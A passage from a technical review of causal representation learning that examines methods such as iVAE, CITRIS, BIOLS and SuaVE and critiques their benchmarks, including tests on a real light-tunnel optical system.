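Only two arrows run between frames, one for each block. A code that stores the sum v = z₁ + z₂ and the difference w = z₁ − z₂ needs four:

v(t) = 0.7v(t−1) + 0.2w(t−1) + noise
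w(t) = 0.2v(t−1) + 0.7w(t−1) + noise

The sparser description is the correct one. But if both coefficients were 0.9, the sum and difference would also need just two arrows, so choosing the sparser description works only if the variables behave differently enough.

Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) made this a general principle, called mechanism sparsity. Among codes that predict the video equally well, their method selects the one with the fewest arrows, counting those between frames and those from actions to variables. The method doesn't require knowing what each action affects. The variables are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each, under conditions on the graph and on how strongly the influences vary. Overlapping actions can serve the same purpose as overlapping cameras. If one action affects the left and middle blocks and another affects the middle and right ones,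 the overlap singles out the middle block.

CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step. This record might come from a robot's control log. The method assigns each coordinate of the code to a variable and predicts the coordinate from the previous frame and that variable's entry in the record. When someone intervenes on the middle block, the coordinates for the left and right blocks should remain as predictable as before, so any coordinate that stops following its usual dynamics must contain information about the middle block.

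CITRIS's guarantee covers only what the interventions change. If they only move an object sideways, CITRIS can isolate its horizontal position but might assign its height to another variable. Whoever records the intervention targets also already knows the variables, like the engineer who moves the robot arm's joints one at a time.

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many temporal methods assume variables don't affect one another within a frame. This assumption would fail if a camera took one photograph a minute and the blocks responded to one another within seconds. According to their review, a later method by Lippe and colleagues allows such effects, but only if actions remove them.

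Some systems have no natural frames at all. Ren, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry*, study hidden events in continuous time, such as the firing of neurons or the accumulation of mutations in a tumour. In their model, the rate of event type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(t − s) dNⱼ(s)

where μᵢ is a base rate, Nⱼ counts the events of type j, and φᵢⱼ describes how an event of type j raises the rate of type i afterwards. Suppose neuron A fires twice a second, and each spike adds 0.5e^(−τ) per second to neuron B's rate τ seconds later. Each spike of A then causes half a spike of B on average, or one extra spike per second.

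If spikes are recorded only as counts per second, a spike of A and the spike of B that it triggers can fall into the same count, which loses their order. Ren and colleagues therefore aim to recover an equivalence class of discrete-time models that converge to the true process as the counting intervals shrink. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for full identifiability, even when the mixing loses information. They also introduce MUTATE, a VAE for such processes, and apply it to simulations and to problems in genomics and neuroscience. An arrow in these models means that one type of event raises the rate of another. An unmodeled cause that triggers both, one slightly later than the other, could produce the same pattern.

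### Labels and ordinary training

The identifiable VAE, or iVAE, of Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) uses a recorded label u, such as the time of day or the laboratory where someone took the picture. It assumes that the latent variables are independent once we know the label. Comparing the images for two labels cancels the camera's effect on the density, as it did for interventions:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [log p(zᵢ | u) − log p(zᵢ | u₀)]

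If each variable is Gaussian with variance 1 and the label only shifts its mean, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Each additional label gives another weighted sum. With d variables and d + 1 sufficiently different labels, these sums determine the variables up to a linear map and a shift. If the label also changes the variances, 2d + 1 sufficiently different labels are enough to separate the variables.

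Causal variables can violate the independence assumption. Suppose the label changes the distribution of both noise terms in the two-block scene but leaves the arrow in place. Given the label, the brightness values are still dependent, while the noise terms are independent. An iVAE would therefore recover the noise terms rather than the brightness values, and the arrow would again be hidden in its decoder.

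Two further results concern training methods that nobody designed to find hidden variables. One is contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to pick out an image's partner from among unrelated images. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) assume that the latent variables are spread uniformly over a sphere and that partners lie close together:

p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z̃)

The encoder scores each candidate by the dot product of the two codes. The best possible scores equal z·z̃ apart from a constant, so the code must preserve the angles between latent vectors. The code therefore equals the true latent vector up to a rotation or reflection.

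Plain classification can have a similar effect. Reizinger and colleagues (2024) assume that the latent vectors for each class c cluster around a direction v_c on a sphere. If the classes are equally common and equally concentrated, the true log-odds between classes a and b are

κ(v_a − v_b)·z

A standard classifier computes the log-odds between classes a and b as (w_a − w_b)·h(x), where h(x) is the output of its second-to-last layer and w_a and w_b are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If the two expressions agree across enough different classes, h(x) must be a linear function of z. The network has then recovered the latent variables up to a linear map, although it was trained with only class labels.

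These results may help explain why ordinary networks learn features that are useful for many tasks, but a rotated or linearly mixed code can't be used to answer causal questions about individual blocks. Neither training objective includes a graph or the effects of interventions.

The distributional assumptions are also restrictive. Coordinates spread uniformly over a sphere are uncorrelated, unlike the brightness of linked blocks. The linear intervention methods would not be straightforward to apply to the resulting code, because they assume independent noise. The squares of the coordinates on a sphere add up to 1, so the size of each coordinate is determined by the others.

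### Do the variables need causal assumptions?

The three-camera example recovered every brightness value without any assumption about causes. In their 2024 paper on invariance, Yao and colleagues argue that this is typical of CRL. They present 31 earlier identifiability results as special cases of one theorem with two requirements. The code must keep the information about the variables of interest, and a property known to stay the same across different parts of the data must also stay the same in the code.

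| Data | What stays the same | For which variables |
|---|---|---|
| Several views | The value | Those that all the views share |
| Batches before and after an intervention | The joint distribution | Those that are neither targets nor downstream of one |
| The same batches | The derivative of the log density | Those that are neither targets nor parents of one |
| Video with actions | The prediction from the previous frame | Those that no action targets |
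| One image with labels for several tasks | The part of the code the tasks use | Those that the tasks share |

The user has to know which parts of the data share an invariance, but not why. If a variable has no invariance, the theorem gives no way to recover it unless the variable is independent of the others and the code keeps all the information in the image.

To test whether the reason matters, Yao and colleagues simulated a "nintervention", their name for a change that makes no causal sense. In a chain of three variables, they replaced the middle one with random values but let the third still depend on the old values. For the blocks, this would be like retouching the middle block in finished photographs. The joint distribution of the other two variables stays the same, so by the theorem, a program should be able to recover them as a group. The learned code had an R² of 0.86 and 0.87 for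 these two variables and 0.07 for the middle one. The experiment is small, with linear equations and one kind of change, but it shows that a method can find variables without a genuine intervention.

They also applied the idea to the ant videos from the randomised grooming experiment. For a classifier of grooming behaviour, they used an existing objective that has nothing specifically causal in it. In the notation of the conference version by Yao and colleagues, it is

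Σₖ Rₖ + λ Var(R₁, …, R_K)

where Rₖ is the classifier's average loss on video k. The second term penalises classifiers that work better on some videos than on others. With λ = 0, the bias in the estimated treatment effect was as large as the effect itself. With λ = 100, it fell to 20% of the effect, in the setting where people had labelled only some of the videos. Very large values of λ made the classifier worse. Since training used human labels, this is evidence that invariance is useful, not that a program can discover hidden variables with it.

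One new result that Yao and colleagues derive from the general argument is too broad. In it, one soft intervention per variable recovers each variable separately if the causal order of the targets is known. The counterexample of Brehmer and colleagues, which replaces z₂ by z₁ + z₂, contradicts this as a general claim. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that mixing in another variable always breaks the invariance. The counterexample does not meet this requirement, because an intervention on the left block leaves the derivative with respect to the second coordinate unchanged in both codes.

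A perfect intervention on the right block would settle this by making z₂ independent of z₁. We can describe that independence in purely statistical terms, but we usually expect it for a causal reason: someone has cut the right block off from everything that normally influences it. So we often use causal knowledge to choose which invariances to impose, even when the proof uses only the invariances.

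Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph depends more directly on causal assumptions. They list two ways to get it once each variable has its own coordinate: interventions, or restrictions on the equations such as additive noise. The retouched photographs show why invariance alone is not enough. A program could correctly recover the left and right blocks as a group from these photographs. But anyone who mistook the retouching for an intervention would see the right block stay the same whenever the middle one changed, and would wrongly delete the arrow between them.

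## Fitting a full latent causal model: the comparison with VAE and GraphVAE

Most CRL methods recover the hidden variables first and the graph afterwards, or only one of the two. Subramanian and colleagues fit the variables, the graph and the edge weights together, for linear causal equations with Gaussian noise. Their method returns a distribution over graphs instead of a single graph, so a user can see which arrows remain uncertain. Subramanian's master's thesis, *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models From Low-level Data* (2024), later named the method BIOLS (Bayesian Inference Over Latent SCMs).

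For every image, BIOLS needs a list of the latent variables that the experimenter intervened on, which may be none, one or several.

### From a random graph to an image

BIOLS has a decoder but no encoder. It samples a causal model, generates latent values from that model, and decodes them into images. Training then adjusts the causal model and the decoder to make these images match the real ones.

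The sampled graph must not contain cycles. Subramanian and colleagues guarantee this by writing the table of edge weights as

W = PᵀLᵀP

where P is a permutation matrix that puts the variables in causal order, and L is a triangular matrix that allows arrows only from earlier positions to later ones. For the chain left → middle → right, Lᵀ has a 2 in row 1, column 2, and a 0.5 in row 2, column 3. Suppose the program happens to store the right block as variable 1, the left block as variable 2 and the middle block as variable 3. P then gives position 1 to variable 2, position 2 to variable 3, and position 3 to variable 1. Multiplying the matrices gives W₂₃ = 2 and W₃₁ = 0.5, which is the same chain with different numbering. Every acyclic graph has at least one causal order, so this form covers all of them.

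The program keeps a separate Gaussian distribution for each entry of L and one for the noise variance Σ that all the variables share, which makes 11 distributions for five variables and 191 for twenty. A "horseshoe" prior, with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, pulls small weights towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

Orders are harder to learn because they are discrete, and there are 120 of them for five variables and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. BIOLS uses a continuous approximation called Gumbel-Sinkhorn sampling. A small network takes the sampled L and Σ and returns a score for placing each variable in each position. The program then draws an order in four steps:

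1. Add random noise to every score, so that different draws can favour different orders.
2. Divide the scores by a temperature τ and exponentiate them.
3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until each of them sums to 1. This gives a "soft" permutation.
4. Find the one-to-one assignment of variables to positions with the highest total, using the Hungarian algorithm.

Suppose there are two variables, and the noisy scores are 1 for keeping the current order and 0 for swapping. The soft permutation has 0.73 on its diagonal at temperature τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.2, so a lower temperature brings it closer to a real permutation. The program generates images with the hard assignment from step 4, which keeps the graph acyclic. But a slight change in a score usually leaves the hard assignment the same, so the hard assignment provides no gradient, and the program computes gradients through the soft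 permutation instead.

Next, the program applies the intervention record. Column t of W contains the weights of all arrows into variable t, so the program sets that column to zero for any image in which the experimenter forced variable t. Forcing the middle block deletes the weight of 2 but keeps the 0.5, because the arrow to the right block is in the middle block's row. The program then generates the variables in causal order, each from its parents and its own noise, and decodes them.

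Training maximises an evidence lower bound for the whole dataset D:

E[log p(D | Z)] − KL(q(L, Σ) ‖ p(L)p(Σ)) − E[KL(q(P | L, Σ) ‖ p(P))]

Here Z contains the latent values for all images, q is the learned distribution, and p(P) gives every order the same probability. The first term rewards a match between generated and real images. The other two terms keep the distribution over causal models close to the prior. A VAE's bound also has a divergence term for the latent values, which the BIOLS bound lacks.

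### Results with and without the true order

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with 5, 10 and 20 latent variables, which they projected to 100 measurements. They varied the graphs' density by using degrees of 1, 2 and 4, and generated 20 graphs for each setting. Edge weights ranged from 0.5 to 2 in magnitude. With five variables, they used 500 samples without interventions and 2,000 with them, 100 for each of 20 randomly chosen sets of targets. With ten variables, they used 20,000 interventional samples.

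| Map from variables to data | Causal order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Given | Exact graph for five variables (expected SHD 0, AUROC 1) |
| Linear | Learned | Graph still recovered very well for five variables |
| Nonlinear (a random three-layer network) | Given | Graph and variables recovered, with better scores than VAE and GraphVAE |
| Nonlinear | Learned | About as good as an empty graph, in a test with six variables |

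The last row is the hardest case and the closest to the original problem. Subramanian and colleagues relate the failure in this case to theorems in which a nonlinear mixing leaves the order of the variables undetermined. But those theorems concern how to number the variables, and in BIOLS the intervention record already fixes the numbering. Variable 2, for example, is the one whose incoming arrows the program cuts whenever the record lists target 2. The failure may therefore come more from the difficulty of searching over orders than from a lack of information in the data.

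For the same reason, supplying the true order gives BIOLS information about the graph. With named targets, the order rules out half of the possible arrows before training starts. If nothing tied a latent variable to a particular block, a program could fix the order in advance without restricting what it can learn, because the first variable would come to represent whichever block comes first.

In the densest setting with five variables, every variable has four neighbours, so every pair has an arrow. Anyone who knows the order and the density can therefore draw the whole graph without looking at the data. The sparser graphs are a more meaningful test because the program still has to infer which of the ten possible arrows exist.

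The image experiments used the "chemistry" environment of Ke and colleagues, with five or ten blocks whose intensities follow a linear SCM. BIOLS again scored much better than VAE and GraphVAE on the graph, weights and variables. The thesis fixes the order throughout and uses five new random graphs per setting, and BIOLS's expected SHD there was between 0 and 1.

The latent variables are easier to recover from these images than from most photographs. In the thesis, each block stays in one place and its intensity is proportional to one latent variable, apart from some pixel noise. Grouping the pixels whose intensities rise and fall together and averaging each group would give a good estimate of every variable without a neural network. The hidden-variable problem would then become ordinary causal discovery with known interventions and a known order.

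### The missing encoder

An image usually reveals a lot about the latent values that produced it. If the left block is bright in a photograph, its latent brightness must be high. A VAE uses its encoder to extract this information from the photograph. BIOLS instead draws the brightness from the causal model, using the photograph's intervention record but not its pixels.

Subramanian and colleagues justify this by equating the posterior p(Z | G, Θ, D) with the prior p(Z | G, Θ), where G is the graph and Θ its parameters. They argue that the graph, the weights and the noise distribution completely determine the distribution of the latent variables. These determine the distribution across all images, but not the values in a particular image. The posterior equals the prior only if the images contain no further information about the latent variables. In the thesis, Subramanian describes the same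 factorisation as an approximation.

The objective is still a valid lower bound, but it can be very loose. Consider one latent variable z with mean 0 and variance 1, and one pixel x = z + noise, where the noise has variance 0.01. There are no interventions. Here is the average squared reconstruction error of three programs:

| Program | Error |
|---|---|
| True decoder, with z inferred from the pixel | 0.01 |
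| True decoder, with z drawn from the prior | 2.01 |
| Decoder that always returns 0 | 1.01 |

A program that draws the latent variables from the prior compares each photograph with an unrelated one, so the true decoder does worse than one that returns the same blank image every time. The true model's average log p(x) is −1.4, but the bound is −99.1 when the latent variables are drawn from the prior.

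The same problem appears with many variables and a linear decoder A. If ẑ is the sampled code and m is its mean given the intervention, then

E‖x − Aẑ‖² = ‖x − Am‖² + total variance of Aẑ

The first term depends on the causal model only through the average effect of the intervention. The second penalises all variation in the generated images, including variation that the real images have. For untouched images m is zero, so the first term doesn't depend on the model. With this objective, 500 untouched images therefore provide no evidence about the arrows, and mostly push the model towards generating identical images.

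The recovered graphs can still be correct, because interventions with different forced values change the average image, and a model can learn the arrows from those changes. But BIOLS learns from the average effects of known interventions without working out the hidden variables behind each image, so the experiment is not evidence that it can infer those variables.

It also affects the MCC. For an image without interventions, a brightness value drawn from the causal model is independent of the true one, so their expected correlation is zero. If the score uses these draws, a high MCC can only come from the images with interventions. To infer the brightness values in a new photograph, a user would have to invert the decoder or train an encoder afterwards. The empirical Bayes method of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts from the measurements.

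### Which interventions carried the information

*Latent Variable Models for Bayesian Causal Discovery*, a workshop paper by Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues (2022), presented the first version of the method. It used six latent variables, a linear projection to ten measurements and the true causal order. The experiments show how much the method depends on interventions.

Subramanian and colleagues added a training term that compared the model's joint distribution of the latent variables with the true one, and the method then recovered the whole graph from 600 samples without interventions. This was expected because, when the order of the variables is known, the joint distribution of a linear Gaussian model determines every weight.

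Without that help, the method couldn't learn even one missing weight when they supplied all the others. It failed with 1,800 untouched samples, and also with an equal mixture of untouched and interventional samples in which every intervention set its targets to 100. In a separate test on the whole weight matrix, with no interventions, all the scores got worse during training. Adding more of these samples didn't help, but adding up to 3,300 interventional samples did. The best results came from intervening on several variables at once, setting them to values drawn at random between −10 and 10.

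They also found that the reconstruction error kept falling in all experiments, even when the graph did not improve. They concluded that the field needs a training objective where a lower loss guarantees a better graph. The missing encoder may be one reason for this finding, since a model can reduce its error by generating less varied images. But even a program with a perfect encoder could reconstruct the images well with the wrong graph.

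The thesis repeats the comparison between types of intervention with up to 50 latent variables and a linear projection. Each run used 100 sets of targets with 100 samples per set. The AUROC values are approximate readings from plots:

| Interventions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Several targets, random values | 0.97 or higher |
| One target, random values | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Several targets, all forced to 0 | 0.74 to 0.80 |

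The last two results are close to what the order alone would give. A graph with 50 variables has 2,450 possible arrows, and the order rules out 1,225 of them. If 50 arrows are real, a program that is given the order and ranks the remaining arrows at random has an expected AUROC of 0.76, provided AUROC is computed over all possible arrows.

The objective explains much of this pattern. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ again be the images that one unit of left, middle and right brightness adds to the photograph. If the experimenter forces only the left block to a value v, the average image changes by

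v(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃)

A model without arrows can match this by letting its first latent variable brighten all three blocks. It can match the average effects of forcing the other two blocks in the same way, so single-target averages cannot reveal any arrow. If the experimenter forces the left block to v₁ and the middle block to v₂, the average change is

v₁p₁ + v₂(p₂ + 0.5p₃)

The model without arrows predicts an additional v₁(2p₂ + p₃) because it doesn't account for how forcing the middle block cuts the link from the left one, and this error reveals the arrow. When every forced value is 0, which is also the variables' normal average, the average image never changes, so comparing average images can't reveal the arrow.

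Data from single-target interventions can be informative. Squires and colleagues use such data to recover linear models by comparing covariances, which this objective makes little use of. The argument also doesn't explain why single-target interventions improved the results in the smaller workshop experiments.

BIOLS also appears to use more than the names of the targets. The thesis lists "known intervention targets and values" among its assumptions, although the published algorithm shows only the targets as input. If the program also receives the values, it has a label for every forced block, namely its true brightness up to a little noise. The thesis chooses the number of targets at random between one and the total, so with five variables, about one set in five forces all of them. In a dataset with 20 sets of 100 samples, about 400 images would then have a label for every latent variable.

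With those labels, and a linear projection, ordinary regression could do the whole job:

1. Regress the fully labelled images on the forced values, which gives p₁, p₂ and p₃.
2. Use these pictures to work out the latent values in every other image.
3. Regress each variable on the ones before it in the known order, leaving out images in which the experimenter forced it.

The paper calls its setting "unsupervised", in contrast to CausalVAE, which needs labels. If BIOLS receives the forced values, the difference is smaller than "unsupervised" implies.

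### Was the comparison with the VAEs fair?

BIOLS receives the intervention targets, but a standard VAE and GraphVAE have no input for them, and Subramanian notes that both are "not designed to handle learning from interventional data". The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a causal model from the benefit of knowing which variables the experimenter intervened on.

The choice of scores also favours BIOLS. A VAE has no arrows between its latent variables, so it gets the graph scores of an empty graph, whatever it has learned about the images. Beating those scores shows that BIOLS found some arrows, but an empty graph's scores can be computed without training a VAE.

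GraphVAE returns arrows but no linear edge weights, so Subramanian and colleagues set the weight of every predicted arrow to 1. This can penalise GraphVAE for finding a true arrow. If the true weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 in size, and are as often negative as positive, then leaving out a true arrow adds 1.75 to the squared error on average, while including it with a weight of 1 adds 2.75. On this score, a GraphVAE that recovered the exact graph would on average do worse than a VAE with no arrows.

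GraphVAE's variables are also unnamed. If the model learned the correct chain but stored the blocks in a different order, its graph would score lower unless someone first matched its variables to the true ones.

The thesis adds a stronger baseline, the implicit latent causal model of Brehmer and colleagues, which learns from images before and after an intervention. One version infers the intervention targets, and another is given the true ones. BIOLS had better graph scores than both in simulations with five variables. This comparison has a different problem, because the theory behind the baseline assumes one target per intervention, while most of the simulated interventions had several. BIOLS was also given the causal order. The thesis leaves the baseline out of the image experiments because it was difficult to run on image data.

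BIOLS does scale to more variables. The thesis reports that the implicit model becomes hard to train with more than eight to ten variables, while BIOLS handled 50. Training BIOLS on 12,000 pairs of samples with 50 variables took 166 minutes.

### Another method on the same kind of images

*Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the chemistry environment to test a method that has an encoder. SuaVE (structural causal variational autoencoder) receives an environment label u with each image, and its edge weights and noise distributions depend on u. It doesn't require a record of which variables changed. Its prior is a linear SCM with a preset order of variables, and its encoder infers the latent variables from the image and the label. Presetting the order doesn't restrict the model here, because no intervention record specifies which latent variable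 is which.

The images contained a diamond, a triangle and a square, with the causal chain diamond → triangle → square. The rivals were a β-VAE and a version of CausalVAE without labels. Liu and colleagues report the correlation of each learned variable with each true one. Pairing the variables in the order listed gives the first column below, while the second uses the best pairing, as the MCC requires:

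| Method | Average correlation, listed order | Average correlation, best pairing |
|---|---|---|
| SuaVE | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| β-VAE | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 0.34 | 0.54 |

SuaVE is still far ahead after this correction, but correlations between the true variables also raise the scores. SuaVE's second learned variable has correlations of 0.74, 0.99 and 0.84 with the three true ones, so a latent code that repeated it three times would get an MCC of 0.86.

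To check the graph, Liu and colleagues changed one learned variable at a time and looked at the decoded images. Changing the first variable altered all three objects, changing the second altered the triangle and the square, and changing the third altered only the square. This is consistent with the chain, but also with a graph that has an extra arrow from the diamond directly to the square. In the β-VAE and CausalVAE, changing any single variable altered all the objects.

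Neither rival received the environment label u, and this version of CausalVAE ran without the labels it was designed to use. The iVAE would be a fairer rival because it receives u, as SuaVE does, but has no causal links in its prior. It doesn't appear in the image comparison. On synthetic data with causal links, SuaVE recovered the variables better than iVAE did. When Liu and colleagues removed the links, iVAE did slightly better. These synthetic results are better evidence that the causal prior helps, because both methods had the same label and the same encoder and decoder architecture.

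SuaVE's high correlation is an experimental result that its theorem does not guarantee. The theorem requires a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish, because otherwise a constant part of each influence could move into the decoder. The simulated weights ranged from 0.1 to 2, so replacing z₂ with z₂ − 0.1z₁ would give weights between 0 and 1.9 and fit the images equally well. SuaVE has a penalty that can enforce the reference condition, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it made little difference. They argue that independently drawn weights are unlikely to share a constant part, but with a finite set of environments, we can subtract a constant from any set of weights.

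Their test on brain activity includes a better way to score the graph of a VAE. They took signals from six brain regions of one person, recorded over 84 days, and treated the signals as latent variables by passing them through a random nonlinear function. SuaVE learned links between the recovered signals directly. For the β-VAE, they ran the PC algorithm on its latent variables after training. They then compared the links, ignoring direction, with known anatomical connections:

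| Method | Average SHD |
|---|---|
| SuaVE | 5.0 |
| β-VAE, then the PC algorithm | 5.8 |
| CausalVAE without labels, which linked every pair | 9.0 |
| No links | 6 |

The last row follows from the one above it. Six regions have 15 possible links, and linking all of them gives nine errors, so six links are real and an empty graph misses all six. On average, SuaVE made only one error fewer than the empty graph, and it beat the β-VAE with a separate causal discovery step by less than one error. The anatomical connections are also an imperfect reference, since two connected regions need not influence each other while a person is at rest.

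### What a decisive comparison would include

A comparison that showed the benefit of learning a latent causal model would need the following:

1. **The same information for every method.** If BIOLS knows the targets, forced values and causal order, its rivals need them too. A VAE could receive the targets and values as extra inputs to its encoder and prior.
2. **A graph for every method.** A VAE or iVAE needs a causal discovery step after training, with access to the intervention record, and a regression step for the weights.
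3. **A version of BIOLS with an encoder.** Keeping everything else the same would show how much the method loses by drawing latent values without looking at the image.
4. **Simple baselines.** These include an empty graph, random graphs that respect the known order, and regression on the forced values. For block images, they also include averages over groups of correlated pixels.
5. **Latent values from new, untouched images.** This would test whether a method can read the variables when nobody has recorded them.
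6. **An unknown order and a nonlinear mixing.** Subramanian and colleagues found this combination the hardest, and the thesis avoids it by fixing the order.

Two 2026 papers contain parts of such a comparison. Wu and colleagues compare different graphs within the same method, but they supply the graphs instead of learning them. The 2026 journal version of the study by Liu and colleagues learns the graph and includes a competing method given the same environment label, but only outside the image experiment. It doesn't include BIOLS. Neither paper tests whether fitting the variables, graph and weights together works better than finding the variables first and then running causal discovery with the same intervention record.

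## Tests on a real optical experiment and on simulated scenes

Simulated blocks that stay in place are among the easiest test images. Real photographs are harder, but usually nobody knows the true values of their hidden variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) solved this problem in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* by photographing a machine whose settings they chose.

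### A light tunnel with five known controls

The machine is a "light tunnel", a long box with a light source at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames before it reaches a camera. A computer controls five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the filters' angles θ₁ and θ₂. Other instruments record the current the light source draws, the light intensity at three positions, and the angle of each filter.

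The five settings serve as the latent variables. The computer draws them from an SCM, the tunnel produces photographs and sensor readings from them, and the CRL methods have to recover the settings.

The physics is simple. Until the camera overexposes, pixel values are roughly linear in the brightness of the LEDs. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ accounts for the light that leaks through even when the polarisers are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles. The pairs (10°, 40°) and (30°, 60°), for example, dim the light equally. What distinguishes them is a halo at the edge of the picture, where light reflects off the frames. Different settings therefore do produce different images, as most of the theorems require, but the evidence for each separate angle is in a small part of the image.

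The photographs are also noisy. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add their own noise, and the relative strength of these two sources depends on the polarisers. The resulting noise is more complicated than the same kind of noise added to every clean image.

To find out how much these imperfections matter, Gamella and colleagues built a simulated version of the tunnel. They trained a small neural network on 108,900 tunnel photographs to turn the five settings into an image, and used formulas to compute the sensor readings. The simulator has no noise, so the same settings always give the same output.

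The benchmark tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about the causal model, because the researchers wrote the SCM themselves. Gamella and colleagues also stress that a method that can't handle this tunnel will probably fail on messier systems, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

### The contrastive method on real and simulated images

The first test used the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains classifiers to distinguish interventional from observational data. The settings followed a linear SCM with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes. The dataset had 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each setting, 60,000 in all.

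| Images | MCC | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

These are averages over five training runs. An MCC of 0.285 is low, because with five independent variables, a code that stored one of them perfectly and nothing about the others would score 0.2.

The program keeps as many arrows as the true graph has, a number a real user wouldn't know. Every missing arrow therefore comes with a false one, and because a reversal counts twice here, each such error adds 2 to the graph's SHD. On the simulated images, every run had an SHD of exactly 2, meaning one misplaced or reversed arrow. On the real images, the learned graphs averaged almost four such errors, or an SHD of almost 8. If five variables have five true arrows, random graphs with five arrows have an average SHD of 7.5, and an empty graph has an SHD of 5.

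The interventions shifted the mean of their target. If they had left the arrows into the target in place, they would have changed only its noise, which is not enough to identify the graph. But *CIDER-FM* (2026), a paper on foundation models for causal inference that reuses the dataset, describes the targets' values as randomised, which would remove those arrows. The nearly correct graphs from the simulated images also suggest that the data contained enough information to identify the graph.

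Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to image noise, and suggest that noise makes the interventions harder to detect. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate noise, because the simulator also smooths away some of the fine detail in the halo. The interventions were large too, shifting the target by 0.7 to 2 standard deviations of its noise term, and a supervised network could predict the five settings from real photographs with an R² of 0.976. If the settings can be predicted that accurately despite the noise, a good classifier should be able to detect such large shifts. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

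Some of the trouble may come from training. In early trials, the method failed whenever the SCM's noise terms had a nonzero mean. In theory this should make no difference, because the encoder can subtract a constant. Tuning didn't help much. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of training settings, and the average recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36.

### Colours without polariser angles

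The second test used the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, which looks for variables that two sets of measurements share. Gamella and colleagues divided the tunnel's output into four views:

| View | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Camera images | All five settings |
| Current, and light sensors in front of the second polariser | Red, green and blue |
| First angle sensor | θ₁ |
| Second angle sensor | θ₂ |

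Comparing the camera with the second view should recover the three colours as a group, and comparing it with an angle sensor should recover the measured angle. Gamella and colleagues also specified which coordinates to compare, instead of having the program learn them.

The method recovered the colours fairly well. With typical training settings, R² was about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. It did so even though different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. But the same coordinates predicted θ₂ with an R² of about 0.64, although the second view doesn't depend on θ₂. The SCM makes the settings correlated, so the coordinates can predict θ₂ without encoding it. These correlations may also have raised the colour scores, especially green's.

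The angles should have been easier to recover. An angle sensor's reading is almost a perfect linear function of the true angle, so the program effectively had a label for every photograph and only had to find something in the image that matched it. The encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the image encoder did not recover the angles.

When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with an ordinary supervised loss, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. This shows that the images contain the necessary information and that the network can extract it. The training objective was the main difference. They hypothesize that the three colour channels make the colours easy to find, while the traces of the angles are harder to find without supervision.

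### CITRIS and the moving light

To test CITRIS, which learns from video and a record of interventions, Gamella and colleagues varied the settings over time. The brightness of red and the angle of the first polariser drifted at random. Green's brightness followed red's, and blue's followed green's. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the time steps, an intervention replaced one setting with a random value.

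A good code would predict each variable from the group of coordinates that CITRIS assigned to it (R² near 1) but not from the other groups (R² near 0). The results were close to the opposite:

| Data | Average R² from the right group | Highest R² from a wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Simulated | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The test images used settings drawn independently of one another, so correlation between the settings can't explain the high scores in the last column. The code contained information about at least one setting, but in the wrong place.

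Gamella and colleagues left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true values of the variables to choose among trained models, because they considered it unrealistic for a user to have these values. Scores during training showed no sign that leaving it out hurt the final result. Training for twice as long, matching the code's size to the number of settings, and fixing the assignment of coordinates in advance didn't help.

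### Wrong assumptions or failed training?

A method can fail because the data violate its theorem's assumptions, or because training doesn't find the solution that the theorem describes. The simulated images help separate these explanations. They have no noise, and the settings satisfy each method's assumptions, so failure on them suggests a problem with training, the network or the amount of data.

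| Test | Real images | Simulated images | Supervised network, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | Failed | Mostly worked | R² 0.976 |
| Multi-view method, colours | Mostly worked | Mostly worked | R² 0.976 for all five settings |
| Multi-view method, angles | Failed | Failed | R² 0.993 |
| CITRIS | Failed | Failed | R² 0.914 |

Only the contrastive method shows the pattern we would expect from violated assumptions. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the other failures probably combine both causes, and they can't rule out the choice of architecture or a shortage of data. The case for a training failure is stronger than that for the polariser angles, since the same network succeeded with a different loss. The simulator smooths the halo, where the angles are visible, but probably leaves them readable. The contrastive method's MCC of 0.891 on simulated images implies an average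 correlation of at least 0.73 for the two angles, even if it recovered the colours perfectly, though some of that could come from correlation with the colours.

An independent team can also get poor results because it runs someone else's code badly. To reduce this risk, Gamella and colleagues used the original code where possible, got help from the developers of the contrastive and multi-view methods, and ran preliminary tests with the settings of the original synthetic experiments. They also report that public, tested code was often missing, which limited the methods they could include. The benchmark therefore covers one method from each of three families, and a poor score for CITRIS does not show that every method for video would do poorly.

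### Corrections and later uses of the tunnel

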